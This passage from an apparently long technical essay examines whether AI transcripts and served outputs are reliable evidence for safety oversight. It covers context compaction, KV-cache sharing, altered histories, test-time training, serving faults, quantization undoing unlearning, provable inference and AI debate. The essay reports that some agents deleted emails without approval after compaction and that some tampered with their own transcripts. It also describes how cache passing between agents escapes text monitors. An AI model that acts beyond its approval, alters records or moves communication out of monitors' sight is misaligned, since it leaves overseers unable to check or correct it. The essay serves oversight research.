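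Neither team tested LLaDA-Guard on the harmful replies that a diffusion model generates under such influence. Even if LLaDA-Guard detected them, it could not safely approve the first sentence of a DiffusionGemma reply until the canvas stopped changing, and a larger canvas would mean a longer wait.

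## Whether the visible text is the whole state

After an AI agent does something harmful, investigators usually start with the transcript. It can explain the agent's behaviour only if nothing else influenced the agent, and for an ordinary left-to-right transformer this holds in an exact sense. With frozen weights $\theta$, the probability of each possible next token $v$ depends on the tokens so far and on nothing else in the system's past:

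$$P(x_{t+1}=v \mid \text{the system's whole history}) = f_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_t)[v].$$

The state of a system is whatever determines how it will behave next. Here it consists of the weights and a list of tokens. The list includes everything the model received or wrote, such as the developer's instructions, the model's reasoning and the results from its tools. A user never sees much of this, so "visible text" means text that someone with the full log can read.

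The key-value cache holds no information beyond the text so far, even though Gemma 3 4B stores 136 kilobytes of internal vectors for every token and the token itself takes only a few bytes to write down. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why. In each layer, a token's key and value are its current vector multiplied by fixed matrices, with the key also rotated by an amount that depends on the token's position. Under the causal mask, that vector depends only on the text so far, so software can recompute the whole cache from the text. The researchers also had six models, with 135 million to 4 billion parameters, generate 30 tokens with and without the cache, taking the top-scoring token each time, and the outputs were identical. These are small models, but the argument follows from the transformer's equations and doesn't depend on size.

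### What a complete record makes possible

An investigator can restore a model's state just before a harmful action by feeding the recorded tokens back in, apart from small numerical differences between machines. They can then run the model from that point a hundred times to see whether the action was typical, or change one sentence to see whether that changes what the model does.

Two copies of a model given the same text assign the same probabilities to what comes next, so tests on one copy are evidence about the others, and an overseer can reset a copy by giving it an earlier text. Some schemes for debate between AIs require such resets.

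The third benefit is that if an operator deletes a false document from the context and the model processes the remaining text again, its internal vectors are the same as if the document had never been there. The model may already have written something based on the document, such as "this server is safe to wipe", and that sentence stays until somebody deletes it too, but it can be found because it is in the visible text.

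Reprocessing the remaining text after deleting a passage takes a lot of computation, but skipping this step breaks the guarantee that the passage no longer affects the model. As Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *KVEraser*, every token after the deleted passage has cached vectors computed while the passage was in view, so removing only the passage's own vectors can fail completely. They trained a module to replace those later vectors with new ones that cancel the passage's influence. As contexts grew from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, the time this took rose by 29.6%, while full recomputation took 17.6 times as long. The module nearly matched recomputation on the kinds of task it was trained for and beat the other approximate methods on unfamiliar ones. However, an operator who uses it must rely on a measured success rate, whereas recomputation would guarantee that the passage's influence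 is gone.

### When the conversation outgrows the window

Long tasks fill the context window. The scaffold then usually asks a model to summarise the work so far, discards the old text and continues from the summary, a step called compaction. The formula still holds for the text the model now receives, but that text is no longer the conversation the user remembers. Obeying an instruction in testing is therefore not enough to show that an agent will keep obeying it through a long session.

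In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until the user said so. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. Afterwards, when the user sent a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The instruction was missing from 75 of the 100 summaries, and 28 of the 30 violations came from those sessions. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the violations to 13, so something besides the missing instruction also contributed. In the session the paper describes in detail, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them.

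In *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026), seven models never broke a rule while it was in their context, but they broke it in 30% of trials after one compaction, which shortens the context by summarizing it. For five of the models, a judge model also checked whether the rule was still present after compaction, both in ordinary cases and in some that Chen had deliberately disturbed. The violation rate was 0% when the rule was present and 38% when it was missing. To separate the effect of the summary from that of the agent, Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of trials after its own summaries but in 53% after DeepSeek's. A developer who tests only the model that acts will miss this, because a different model may write the summary that keeps or drops the rule.

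How often summaries lose instructions depends heavily on the test. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports much better retention than Wang and colleagues do.

| Test | What the summary had to keep | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Salle and colleagues, real coding sessions | 269 requirements and instructions from users | 81% |
| Salle and colleagues, rebuilding a program | Three rules against cheating, at the first summary | 69% |
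| Wang and colleagues, real GitHub issues | Constraints already in the task | At most 28.6% |
| Wang and colleagues, inbox | One instruction to wait | 25% |
| Wang and colleagues, assembled sessions | One inserted instruction | 17% on average |

Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the summarisers and the material. Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller open models and inserted instructions into about 100,000 tokens of other text, often combined from unrelated conversations. In one of their settings, retention reached about 90% with a context of only 10,000 tokens. The 81% figure also includes descriptions of what the user wanted built, which a model needs to continue. In those coding sessions, summaries lost 6.2% of such requirements, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out a missing requirement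 by rereading its own files, but an instruction such as "don't touch the billing code" may appear only in the conversation.

Ordinary benchmarks are unlikely to reveal the loss of rules. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored almost the same however early the scaffold began to summarise, even though rules were disappearing. Salle and colleagues caution against blaming the missing rules for the cheating they saw, because the cheating began before the first summary.

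Losses can build up because each new summary is based on the last. Suppose that an instruction survives each summary with probability 0.98, independently of the others, and that nobody repeats it. Its chance of surviving twenty summaries is

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67.$$

A test with a single summary would have shown a retention rate of 98%. To have a 99% chance of surviving all twenty summaries, the instruction would need a 99.95% chance of surviving each one. If agents broke missing rules as often as in Chen's experiments, the one-in-three chance of losing the instruction would lead to a violation in about one in eight sessions that include a request conflicting with it.

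Real losses don't follow such a simple pattern. In the program-rebuilding test, the first summary lacked 0.92 of the three rules on average, the tenth lacked 1.93 and the thirtieth lacked 2.65. If each summary had lost 31% of the remaining rules, as the first did, fewer than 3% would have been left after ten, but 36% were. One likely reason is that models differ so much. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked 2.73 of the three rules on average, and those by Claude Opus 4.6 lacked 0.51. Some models lose the rules almost at once and others keep most of them, so the first summary is a poor basis for predicting the twentieth. A developer who relies on an instruction lasting through a long session has to measure losses in sessions of that length.

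Asking the summariser to be careful helps less than one would hope. Salle and colleagues' prompt already asked for constraints that should persist. Storing the rules outside the summary works better. Wang and colleagues used a separate program to extract users' constraints and attach them to each summary, which kept over 90% of them. Chen copied the rule back in word for word after every compaction, using about 47 tokens, and violations fell to zero in the main experiments. That method requires someone to identify the rule beforehand, which is easy for a company policy and harder for a remark the user made in passing.

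### State that never appears as text

Compaction changes the text, which shows up in the log, but a server can also change what the model has access to without changing the text. To save memory, some servers discard the cached vectors of tokens that seem unimportant. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) reports that this makes models ignore some of the instructions in a prompt, and that it is hard to predict which. Qasim and colleagues tried five such methods and found that the output matched the uncompressed model's on only 5% to 28% of tokens. An investigator who replays the log with a full cache would then be studying a model with access to instructions the original had lost.

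Conversely, the cache can hold information that the remaining text doesn't. *MEMENTO* (2026) describes models that reason in blocks. After each block, the model writes a short summary, and the software then hides the block from all later tokens. But the summary's cached vectors stay, and the model computed them while the block was still visible. To test whether this mattered, the researchers kept the wording of the summaries and recomputed their vectors without access to the blocks. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 66.1% to 50.8%. The visible text was identical in both conditions, so the 15-point drop came from losing information that only the vectors carried.

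An investigator could still rebuild this model's state from a log that includes the hidden blocks and records when the software hid them, but not from the summaries alone. A log can therefore be complete enough for replay without showing a reader what the model was working from. Some safety arguments need a log that does only one of these things, while others need a log that does both.

Long-term memory makes this more serious. A reviewer can read an agent's text notes before the next session and delete anything suspicious. If the agent stores internal vectors instead, the reviewer has nothing to read, a new session no longer starts clean, and, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed, the limit on hidden serial computation disappears. Exact deletion is still possible if the developer designs for it. *Memory as a cache* (2026) describes a memory divided into blocks, where removing a block leaves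 exactly the memory that would exist if the model had never read that block. In all 40 settings tested with pretrained models, deleting the block that contained a planted fact reduced recall of the fact to the level for a fact that was never planted. In a separate experiment with small models, accuracy fell from about 60% to only 36% after exact deletion, because the model could still infer some answers from its weights and the passage it was reading.

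A monitor can read the messages that agents exchange as text. But if two agents run the same model, one can instead pass its key-value cache directly to the other, which saves the receiver from processing a message from scratch. *LCGuard* (2026) points out that safety mechanisms for groups of agents usually check outputs and tool actions, so they don't limit what such a cache may contain.

Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested how much information these caches carry. They gave one agent four facts linking made-up names to made-up signal words. A second agent received only the first agent's cache and had to choose, from four options, the name linked to a given word. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it answered all 500 cases correctly in each of three runs. With a cache computed from irrelevant facts, it was right 23% to 25% of the time, no better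 than guessing. When it received the cache from a different question, about 64% of its answers matched the other question's answer. The second agent was plainly using the cache's contents, and no transcript of the exchange existed.

The cache's contents hardly mattered on ordinary benchmarks, where the second agent could solve the problem alone. Replacing the cache with one from another question changed accuracy by less than 2.8 points in the main family of models. On a set of medical questions, blanking out the cache lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but using one from the wrong question lowered it by only 0.4. Most of the apparent benefit came from receiving a well-formed cache, even if it was for a different question. A developer who defends cache sharing by its benchmark scores may therefore be giving up readable messages for a gain that has little to do with communication.

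Opaque serial depth is a poor measure of this problem. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) notes in a footnote that agents might share parts of their caches in worrying ways while adding only slightly to the depth. Redwood therefore asks companies to disclose separately whether agents receive parts of each other's caches and whether shared memories are stored as vectors. An assessor can't determine either from a transcript.

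### Altered histories

Many chat services keep nothing between requests. The customer's software resends the whole conversation with each new message and can change earlier turns before doing so. The model's behaviour depends only on the tokens it receives. This lets an investigator replay a true history, but it also means the model has no private memory to check earlier turns against. If the software inserts a turn in which the model agreed to something, the model continues as though it had agreed.

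Two safety arguments hold only if the recorded turns of a conversation are the ones that actually took place. The first is that the transcript is evidence of what a model did and why. The second is that a model that declines a request early in a conversation will take that refusal into account later.

Scaffolds routinely edit histories for benign reasons. One method that Salle and colleagues tested replaces old tool results with a note that the content was cleared. A monitor that reads only the edited version may see an agent act on a fact with no visible source. Another method, which removes the agent's earlier reasoning before the summary is written, lowered GPT-5.4's score on reproducing research papers from 0.59 to 0.43 but did not lower Claude Opus 4.6's, so testing the edit on one model gives only weak evidence of its effect on another.

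Agents can interfere with the record. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that some agents did this to their transcripts in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident. The safest log is one that the server writes as tokens enter and leave the model, before the scaffold edits anything, and stores where the agent can't access it. Caches shared between agents need similar protection. *KVMARK* (2026) proposes a fragile watermark, a hidden pattern that breaks if anyone alters the cache in transit. The watermark can reveal tampering, but it doesn't make the cache's contents readable.

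### Weights that change during use

The formula also requires $\theta$ to stay the same. In test-time training, a system adjusts its weights to each request before answering it. In the simplest version, it takes a small step that makes the prompt $x$ more predictable:

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(x;\theta),$$

where $L$ measures how badly the model predicts the prompt and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The system answers with $\theta'$ and then normally goes back to $\theta$.

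If the model returns to its original weights $\theta$ after each prompt, an investigator who has $\theta$, the prompt and a few settings can still repeat the adjustment, because the new weights depend on nothing else. But test results for $\theta$ can't be assumed to apply to the answers users receive, because those answers come from the adjusted weights. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) found in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* that when models adapted to the prompt alone, the average share of harmful requests that drew at least one harmful answer in ten tries rose from 4% to 17%, though the largest models barely changed. Testers who want a statistical bound would have to include the adjustment step in the system they sample from.

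A system that keeps its weight updates after each conversation loses much more of the guarantee than one that discards them. After a thousand conversations, its weights depend on all of them and on their order. To replay the last one, an investigator also needs either the earlier conversations or a copy of the weights saved just before it. Deleting a user's text from the log doesn't remove its effect on the weights. Two copies that serve different customers gradually become different models. A provider could limit these problems by saving and retesting the weights at fixed intervals. The guarantee would then cover each tested version, but the provider would need to show separately how far the weights can change before the next test.

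### Who wrote which words

Even a complete and unaltered text doesn't determine whose instructions count. The formula takes a list of tokens and has no separate input for the author of each one. Chat services mark authorship with special tokens placed before the developer's, the user's and the model's turns, but these labels enter the network as items in the same list. A company that writes "never disclose customer records" at the top of the context and claims that users can't override it is relying on the model to use the labels to distinguish the company's instructions from the user's.

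Young (2025) argues in *Token Democracy* that the architecture gives safety instructions no authority over a user's message, because every token passes through the same attention and feedforward layers. Young concludes that training produces "mere preferences, not constraints". This description of the architecture is correct. The causal mask does create one difference, since a user's later message can't change the vectors already computed for the developer's instruction, but the weights still determine how much later tokens draw on those vectors.

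Young also makes a stronger claim. For any safety instruction $p$ and any unwanted behaviour $B$, there is supposed to be an input $n'$ such that

$$P(B \mid n') > P(B \mid p, n)$$

for some harmless input $n$. Young describes the supporting reasoning as a conjecture and not a formal proof. The inequality is also too weak for the conclusion, because the instruction $p$ is missing from the left-hand side. It says that some input without the instruction is more dangerous than a harmless input with it, which is hardly surprising. To show that users can override the instruction, Young would need $P(B \mid p, n')$ to be high. The reasoning also appeals to the fact that transformers can approximate a vast range of functions from one sequence to another. That range includes functions that follow the developer whenever the developer and the user disagree.

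Training might supply the ranking that the architecture lacks. This only works if users can't forge the developer's label, which the service can ensure by never converting typed text into that special token. The model can then learn to treat text after the label differently. Chen's results give some indirect support for relying on training. After compaction, violations of arbitrary company policies rose by 50 percentage points, while violations of norms that models tend to follow anyway, such as not disclosing private data, rose by only 6. A norm trained into the weights doesn't depend on a sentence staying in the context. However, refusing to disclose private data is not the same as ranking one author above another, and a trained ranking can still fail on inputs unlike those in training.

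A separate input channel would make authorship part of the design. Young proposes privileged channels for instructions, among other changes. A simple one could add a vector to each token's embedding according to its source:

$$h_t = e_{x_t} + r_{a(t)},$$

where $e_{x_t}$ is the usual embedding, $a(t)$ is the author of token $t$, and $r$ holds one learned vector for each kind of author. Users could not type $r_{\text{developer}}$, so they could not pass as the developer. The network would have dependable information about who wrote what, but its weights would still decide what to do with it.

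Software outside the network can enforce a ranking of instructions without relying on the weights. Some scaffolds preserve the developer's opening message and compact everything else into a summary. When Chen placed a policy in that protected message, compaction caused no additional violations. Compaction raised violations by 50 points when the same policy came from the user, 45 when it came from a stored memory and 33 when it came from a tool's output. The model can still disobey an instruction that has been preserved, but for a rule such as "send no email outside the company", the mail software can block the message whatever the model writes.

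## Whether the output comes from the model that was tested

Software outside the network also decides which copy of a model answers a request, at what numerical precision it runs, and how its probabilities become words. A safety test is good evidence about users' replies only if the live service does all this in the same way as the system the testers used. Write $P(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the tested system gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$. Write $Q(y \mid x, c)$ for the probability that the live service gives that reply in circumstances $c$, which include the time, the machine and everyone else's requests. The service samples honestly if

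$$Q(y \mid x, c) = P(y \mid x) \quad \text{for every } x, y \text{ and } c.$$

Every user then gets output drawn from the distribution that the testers evaluated, with the same weights, precision, settings and sampler, whatever other users are doing. "Honest" describes the output, not anyone's motives, so a software bug can break the condition just as a provider can by secretly switching to a cheaper model.

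Users usually can't tell from a reply whether it came from the model that was tested. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists changes a provider could make without users noticing, such as using a smaller model at busy times, lowering precision, shortening the context, changing the hidden instructions, reducing reasoning, or reusing an old answer to a similar question. Each saves money, and none shows in the text if the provider does it rarely enough.

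### Tests at temperature zero

Testers often set the temperature to zero because they want repeatable results, but this hides any behaviour that never gets the top score. Suppose that one such behaviour is harmful and, whatever the prompt, has a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing at the temperature users get. In ten million queries at the users' temperature, the expected number of cases is

$$10^{7} \times 10^{-5} = 100,$$

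and the chance of seeing none is about $e^{-100}$. Testing at the users' temperature helps only with a large enough sample. A run of 3,000 independent replies would include a case about 3% of the time, and it takes about 300,000 to raise that chance to 95%.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin, in *Model Equality Testing* (2024), make the related complaint that outside audits of commercial services typically use temperature zero, while users often get sampled replies.

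Output at temperature zero isn't fully repeatable in practice either. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes asking a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. The replies, each 1,000 tokens long, came in 80 versions, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

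The cause is rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. Servers save time by processing many users' requests together in a batch, and the software on their graphics chips (GPUs) adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so a reply can depend on how many other people are using the service, even if the model's input for that reply includes nothing they wrote.

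Thinking Machines found that an ordinary forward pass gives exactly the same result every time if the batch is the same, and that the variation does not come from parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, as many engineers had thought. When the company replaced the usual routines with ones that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the new routines, not yet much optimised, took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. They also keep the result the same only on one kind of hardware and software, and large services often use several.

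Even with these variations, running a model at temperature zero can't replace sampling. Rounding can change the output when two options have nearly equal scores, as with "Queens" and "New York City". But if a single token separates the 1-in-100,000 behaviour from a nearly certain harmless reply, their scores at a temperature of one differ by about $\ln(100{,}000) \approx 11.5$, which is far too much for this kind of rounding to overcome.

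### Sharing a server with other users

In some mixture-of-experts models, the output for one user can depend on what other users write as well as on how many of them there are. These models contain separate feedforward networks called experts, and some implementations limit how many tokens each expert can take from one batch. Tokens from different users share that limit, so one user's text can affect the computation for another's. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) showed in a toy experiment that one user's requests could change the model's output for someone else in the same batch.

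A toy experiment is weak evidence of how often this happens in commercial services. Hayes and colleagues also describe changes that remove or greatly reduce the effect, so it depends on how a mixture-of-experts model is implemented. Where the effect occurs, a reply can depend on other prompts in the batch, but a statistical bound on failures requires it to depend only on its own. Testers who fill every batch with their own prompts measure the failure rate only for those batches, while a real user's prompts are batched with other people's. An assessor can check for the problem by asking the developer whether any routing decision for one request uses information from another.

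### Faults in the serving software

In August and September 2025, three overlapping faults changed the replies that Anthropic's customers got from its Claude models. Anthropic attributed the faults solely to infrastructure bugs, according to a summary by the software news site InfoQ (2025).

| Fault | What happened | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Some requests went to servers set up for a different context length | About 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August, and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August |
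| Corrupted output | A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips caused errors during token generation | Requests to Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 on 25–28 August, and to Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September |
| Faulty selection of top tokens | A hidden compiler bug disrupted the step that finds the most likely tokens | Requests to Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks |

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) notes that such a bug went undetected for weeks while it kept the most likely tokens from being chosen. Symptoms users saw in that period included Thai or Chinese characters in replies to English prompts and obvious syntax errors in code.

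The share of requests misrouted does not show how unevenly the fault affected users. Anthropic said its routing was "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server would probably be sent there again with the next message. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during the fault had at least one message misrouted. On Google Cloud, the fault affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests, and a tester would almost certainly have missed it. Elsewhere, a tester who kept being sent to a wrong server might have collected fifty bad replies and treated them as independent samples, although they all resulted from a single routing decision.

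A second episode came from changes to the product built around the model, not from faults in the sampler or the routing. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces complaints from March and April 2026 to a lower default for how much the model reasons, a caching change that dropped earlier reasoning, and a new system prompt intended to shorten replies. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), each change affected a different group of users on a different schedule, while the weights stayed the same. The API, through which customers' own software calls the model, was unaffected. A tester who used only the API would therefore have missed the problems, which were in a different system built on the same weights.

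### Rounded weights

Providers often quantize a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory and time. This can undo unlearning, a safety method in which developers train a model to forget dangerous or private material. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that models tended to recover the forgotten material when the researchers reduced the weights to 4 bits, while at 8 bits they behaved much like the full-precision versions.

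For example, suppose that quantization rounds each weight to one of a set of evenly spaced values from −1 to 1. Four bits can represent 16 values, about 0.13 apart, and eight bits can represent 256, about 0.008 apart. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.30 to 0.32, rounding to four bits turns both numbers into 0.33, so the quantized model has the same weight it would have had without unlearning. With eight bits, the two numbers become 0.302 and 0.318, and most of the change survives. Since unlearning is meant to leave the rest of the model's knowledge alone, many of its changes may be small enough to disappear when rounded.

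The claim that a model has unlearned something therefore applies only at the precision the testers used. A company that downloads the weights and quantizes them to fit a cheaper chip has no reason to think it is undoing a safety measure, unless the developer states that precision as a condition.

### Comparing a service with a trusted copy

Gao and colleagues devised a test that a customer can run without the provider's help, as long as a trusted copy of the model is available. The customer sends the same prompts to the service and to the trusted copy and compares the two sets of replies. Let $y$ and $y'$ be two replies from the trusted copy, $u$ and $u'$ two from the service, and $k$ the number of positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same character. The distance between the two systems is

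$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') + \mathbb{E}\,k(u,u') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(y,u),$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average and MMD for maximum mean discrepancy. It is zero if the two systems have the same distribution, because replies then resemble each other equally within and between the sets. Consider one-symbol answers, Y or N. If the trusted copy answers Y 90% of the time and the service 70%, two replies from the copy match with probability 0.82, two from the service with probability 0.58, and one from each with probability 0.66. The distance is $0.82 + 0.58 - 2 \times 0.66 = 0.08$. To see whether a measured distance could be chance, the customer repeats the calculation with both sets drawn from the trusted copy.

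In simulations with 25 prompts and ten replies to each, the test detected a typical distortion, such as quantization or a watermark, 77.4% of the time. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. The team then tried it on 31 endpoints, the addresses to which customers' software sends requests, where nine companies offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven endpoints differed from Meta's published weights, and no audit cost more than a dollar. At the time, only two of the companies disclosed changes that would alter the distribution of replies. Together AI, which Liang had co-founded, was one of the nine companies, and all its endpoints passed. The paper discloses the connection.

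One company's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. Its replies varied less than they should have, which could have come from different sampler settings rather than different weights. The test can detect a difference but not its cause. It is also unlikely to detect rare harms, since a service that misbehaves once in 1,000 replies would misbehave an average of 0.25 times in 250 samples.

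Researchers have since used the test on shadow APIs, unofficial services that claim to give access to well-known commercial models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared three of them with the official versions and found that one service's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" gave replies distinguishable from the official models' on two benchmarks. It warns that passing the test does not prove a service is faithful, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. *From Models to Services* (2026) reviews ways to verify what a provider serves and finds that this test is the only one a customer can run alone. If the official service is itself in doubt and its weights are secret, customers can only compare its current replies with its past ones. They might notice a change since last month, but not a difference from the model that a safety institute tested before release.

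With more cooperation, a check can follow individual tokens. Many samplers add a random number $g_i$, multiplied by the temperature, to each token's score $z_i$ and pick the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a formula that starts from a seed, so anyone who knows the seed can reproduce them. Karvonen and colleagues run the finished text through a trusted copy and measure how far the provider's token $t$ falls short of the winner:

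$$\delta_t = \max_i\,(z_i + \tau g_i) - (z_t + \tau g_t).$$

An honest provider's tokens matched the trusted copy's more than 98% of the time, with small gaps where rounding differed. The researchers could detect 4-bit weights almost perfectly from 300 tokens. Detecting an 8-bit key-value cache was harder and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. This method checks the sampler as well as the weights. Other methods record a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal vectors. The fingerprint is more sensitive to changes in the weights, but it shows only that the model could have processed the text, not that its sampler chose it.

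The checker still needs the weights, the sampler's code and the seed, so outsiders can check only open models. Without the seed, outsiders can run spot checks at temperature zero, which would catch honest mistakes but reveal little about a dishonest provider's ordinary traffic.

### Proof without the weights

Cryptography can be used to check a service without seeing its weights. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve. The provider publishes a commitment to a model, a kind of digital seal, and then proves that a reply came from that model. Solberg (in *Sable*) and Song released competing systems the same month.

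| System | What a valid proof shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| FlashProve, from Anthropic | By default, that one token is the sealed model's top choice | Sampling, and whether the provider cut the reply short |
| Sable, from Solberg | That every token follows from the model, the prompt and the seed, including where the reply stops | Secrecy, since repeated proofs would leak closed weights |
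| FlashProve-Next, from Song | That most of the computation stays within rounding tolerance of the sealed model | Up to just under half of the computation or the tokens, at the default settings |

Song's tolerance is wide because the proof examines only a random sample of the computation. Lowering it from a half to a tenth takes 2,073 samples instead of 315, which is about 6.6 times as much work. The default tolerance is meant to catch wholesale substitutions, such as sending an entire request to a cheaper model, and would not protect a guarantee about rare harms.

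FlashProve and Sable replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, because a proof needs a calculation with exactly one right answer. The proof therefore applies to a slightly different model. In Solberg's tests on ordinary text, the whole-number version had the same top token as the original at 86.3% of positions. For two other models, whole-number versions scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A similar score on a knowledge test is weak evidence of similar behaviour on harmful requests, so the safety tests would have to cover the whole-number version too.

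The provider must also serve that version. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) points out that a proof about an exact replay is not evidence that the earlier run in ordinary arithmetic took place. *IMMACULATE* (2026) instead checks whether the provider's recorded run stayed within an allowed numerical distance of the full-precision model. In every case, the seal has to match the system that the testers examined. If the testers keep no record of which sealed model they tested, users will have proof that their replies came from a particular model but no way to connect that model with a safety result.

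Proving that a reply came from a particular model is quickly becoming faster. In late 2025, Karvonen and colleagues cited an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply from a model with 13 billion parameters. Sable takes 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens and a model with 32 billion parameters. That is still 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times. A provider could instead prove a random sample of replies. If a proof takes 50 times as much computation as a reply, proving one reply in 1,000 adds 5% to the total. For a million replies, the provider would check 1,000. If 1% of replies came from the wrong model and the provider could not predict which ones it would have to prove, the chance of missing all of them would be $0.99^{1000}$,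 about 1 in 23,000. If only one reply in 100,000 were wrong, the same number of checks would miss the problem 99% of the time.

### When a difference is small enough to ignore

Engineers can fairly reply that most serving differences are tiny and harmless. Reading "New York City" instead of "Queens" makes nobody less safe, and requiring every chip to give identical results would slow services down for little benefit.

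Whether this answer is good enough depends on whether the errors add up or cancel. Suppose a change in the server shifts each token's log probability by 0.01, which changes the probability by about 1%. If all the shifts in a 500-token reply went the same way, they would multiply the reply's probability by $e^{0.01 \times 500} = e^{5} \approx 148$. A behaviour with a probability of 1 in 100,000 could become as common as 1 in 700. If the shifts are independent and equally likely to go up or down, most of them cancel. The typical total is then $0.01 \times \sqrt{500} \approx 0.22$, a factor of about 1.25 in either direction, and the 100 expected cases in ten million queries become 80 or 125.

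There is no reason to expect ordinary rounding to shift outputs towards harm. If someone has measured the size of the shifts on the live service, and the tested failure rate is well below the promised limit, the engineers' reply is sufficient. It fails for a model that has unlearned something, because 4-bit rounding can push many weights back towards their old values at once. It also fails when the differences fall on a few people, as they did with Anthropic's sticky routing, because the average can be small even when those people get most of the bad replies.

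Training can also magnify small differences. In reinforcement learning, one program usually generates the model's attempts and another updates the weights, and the two round numbers differently. In an experiment by Thinking Machines, the model's reward collapsed partway through training when nothing corrected for this mismatch. When the two programs' arithmetic matched exactly, training ran smoothly without a correction.

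A rare sampling error can matter a great deal if it changes the start of a refusal, because safety training relies heavily on a refusal's first few words, as Qi and colleagues found. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that made the sampler choose 1% of tokens at random from the 32 most likely. In a long essay, this might look like an occasional odd word, but it would also make about 0.97% of refusals begin with a different token, and some of those replies could turn harmful. A milder bug, which chose between the two most likely tokens, would change the start of about 0.5% of refusals. On one of the models, the standard score used by Karvonen and colleagues could not reliably distinguish the milder bug from harmless differences between types of GPU, although scores that gave more weight to rare, large gaps could.

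## Debate between copies of a model

Most of the checks described so far depend on a person, a classifier or a monitor that can recognise a bad answer. For questions too hard to judge directly, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems, which can be copies of one model, argue in front of a weaker judge. Both see the question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, and developers would use the verdicts as rewards in training. The trained model could then answer questions without a debate.

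The proposal rests on the hope that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In a small test, two programs argued about a handwritten digit by each showing an image classifier a few of its pixels. With six pixels in total, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

### What the debate theorem promises

Suppose one debater, Alice, gives a false count of the primes below a million. The judge can't count them, but the other debater, Bob, can make Alice give a separate count for each half of the range. Since her total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too. Bob points to it, Alice splits that half again, and so on. After about 20 splits, the dispute is about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

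Irving and colleagues generalise this. Let $H$ be the judge's procedure, which must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. A debate settles a yes-or-no question $q$ if

$$\text{the answer to } q \text{ is yes} \iff \exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots) = 1.$$

In words, Alice can open with a statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge says yes. The theorem is that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which Alice can do this, in a polynomial number of statements, exactly when the correct answer is yes. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. That includes perfect play in any board game of limited length.

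The theorem assumes that both debaters play optimally, however much computation this takes, and that they are strictly opposed. It also assumes that the judge applies $H$ without error to statements with an exact meaning. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve all of PSPACE.

The debate guarantee assumes nothing about how the debaters are built. Irving and colleagues consider debaters that remember earlier debates, and note that this does not change optimal play in a zero-sum game. In the prime-counting debate, a secret notebook would not help Alice either, because a false total still leads to a false count in one of the halves.

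### Questioning a saved copy

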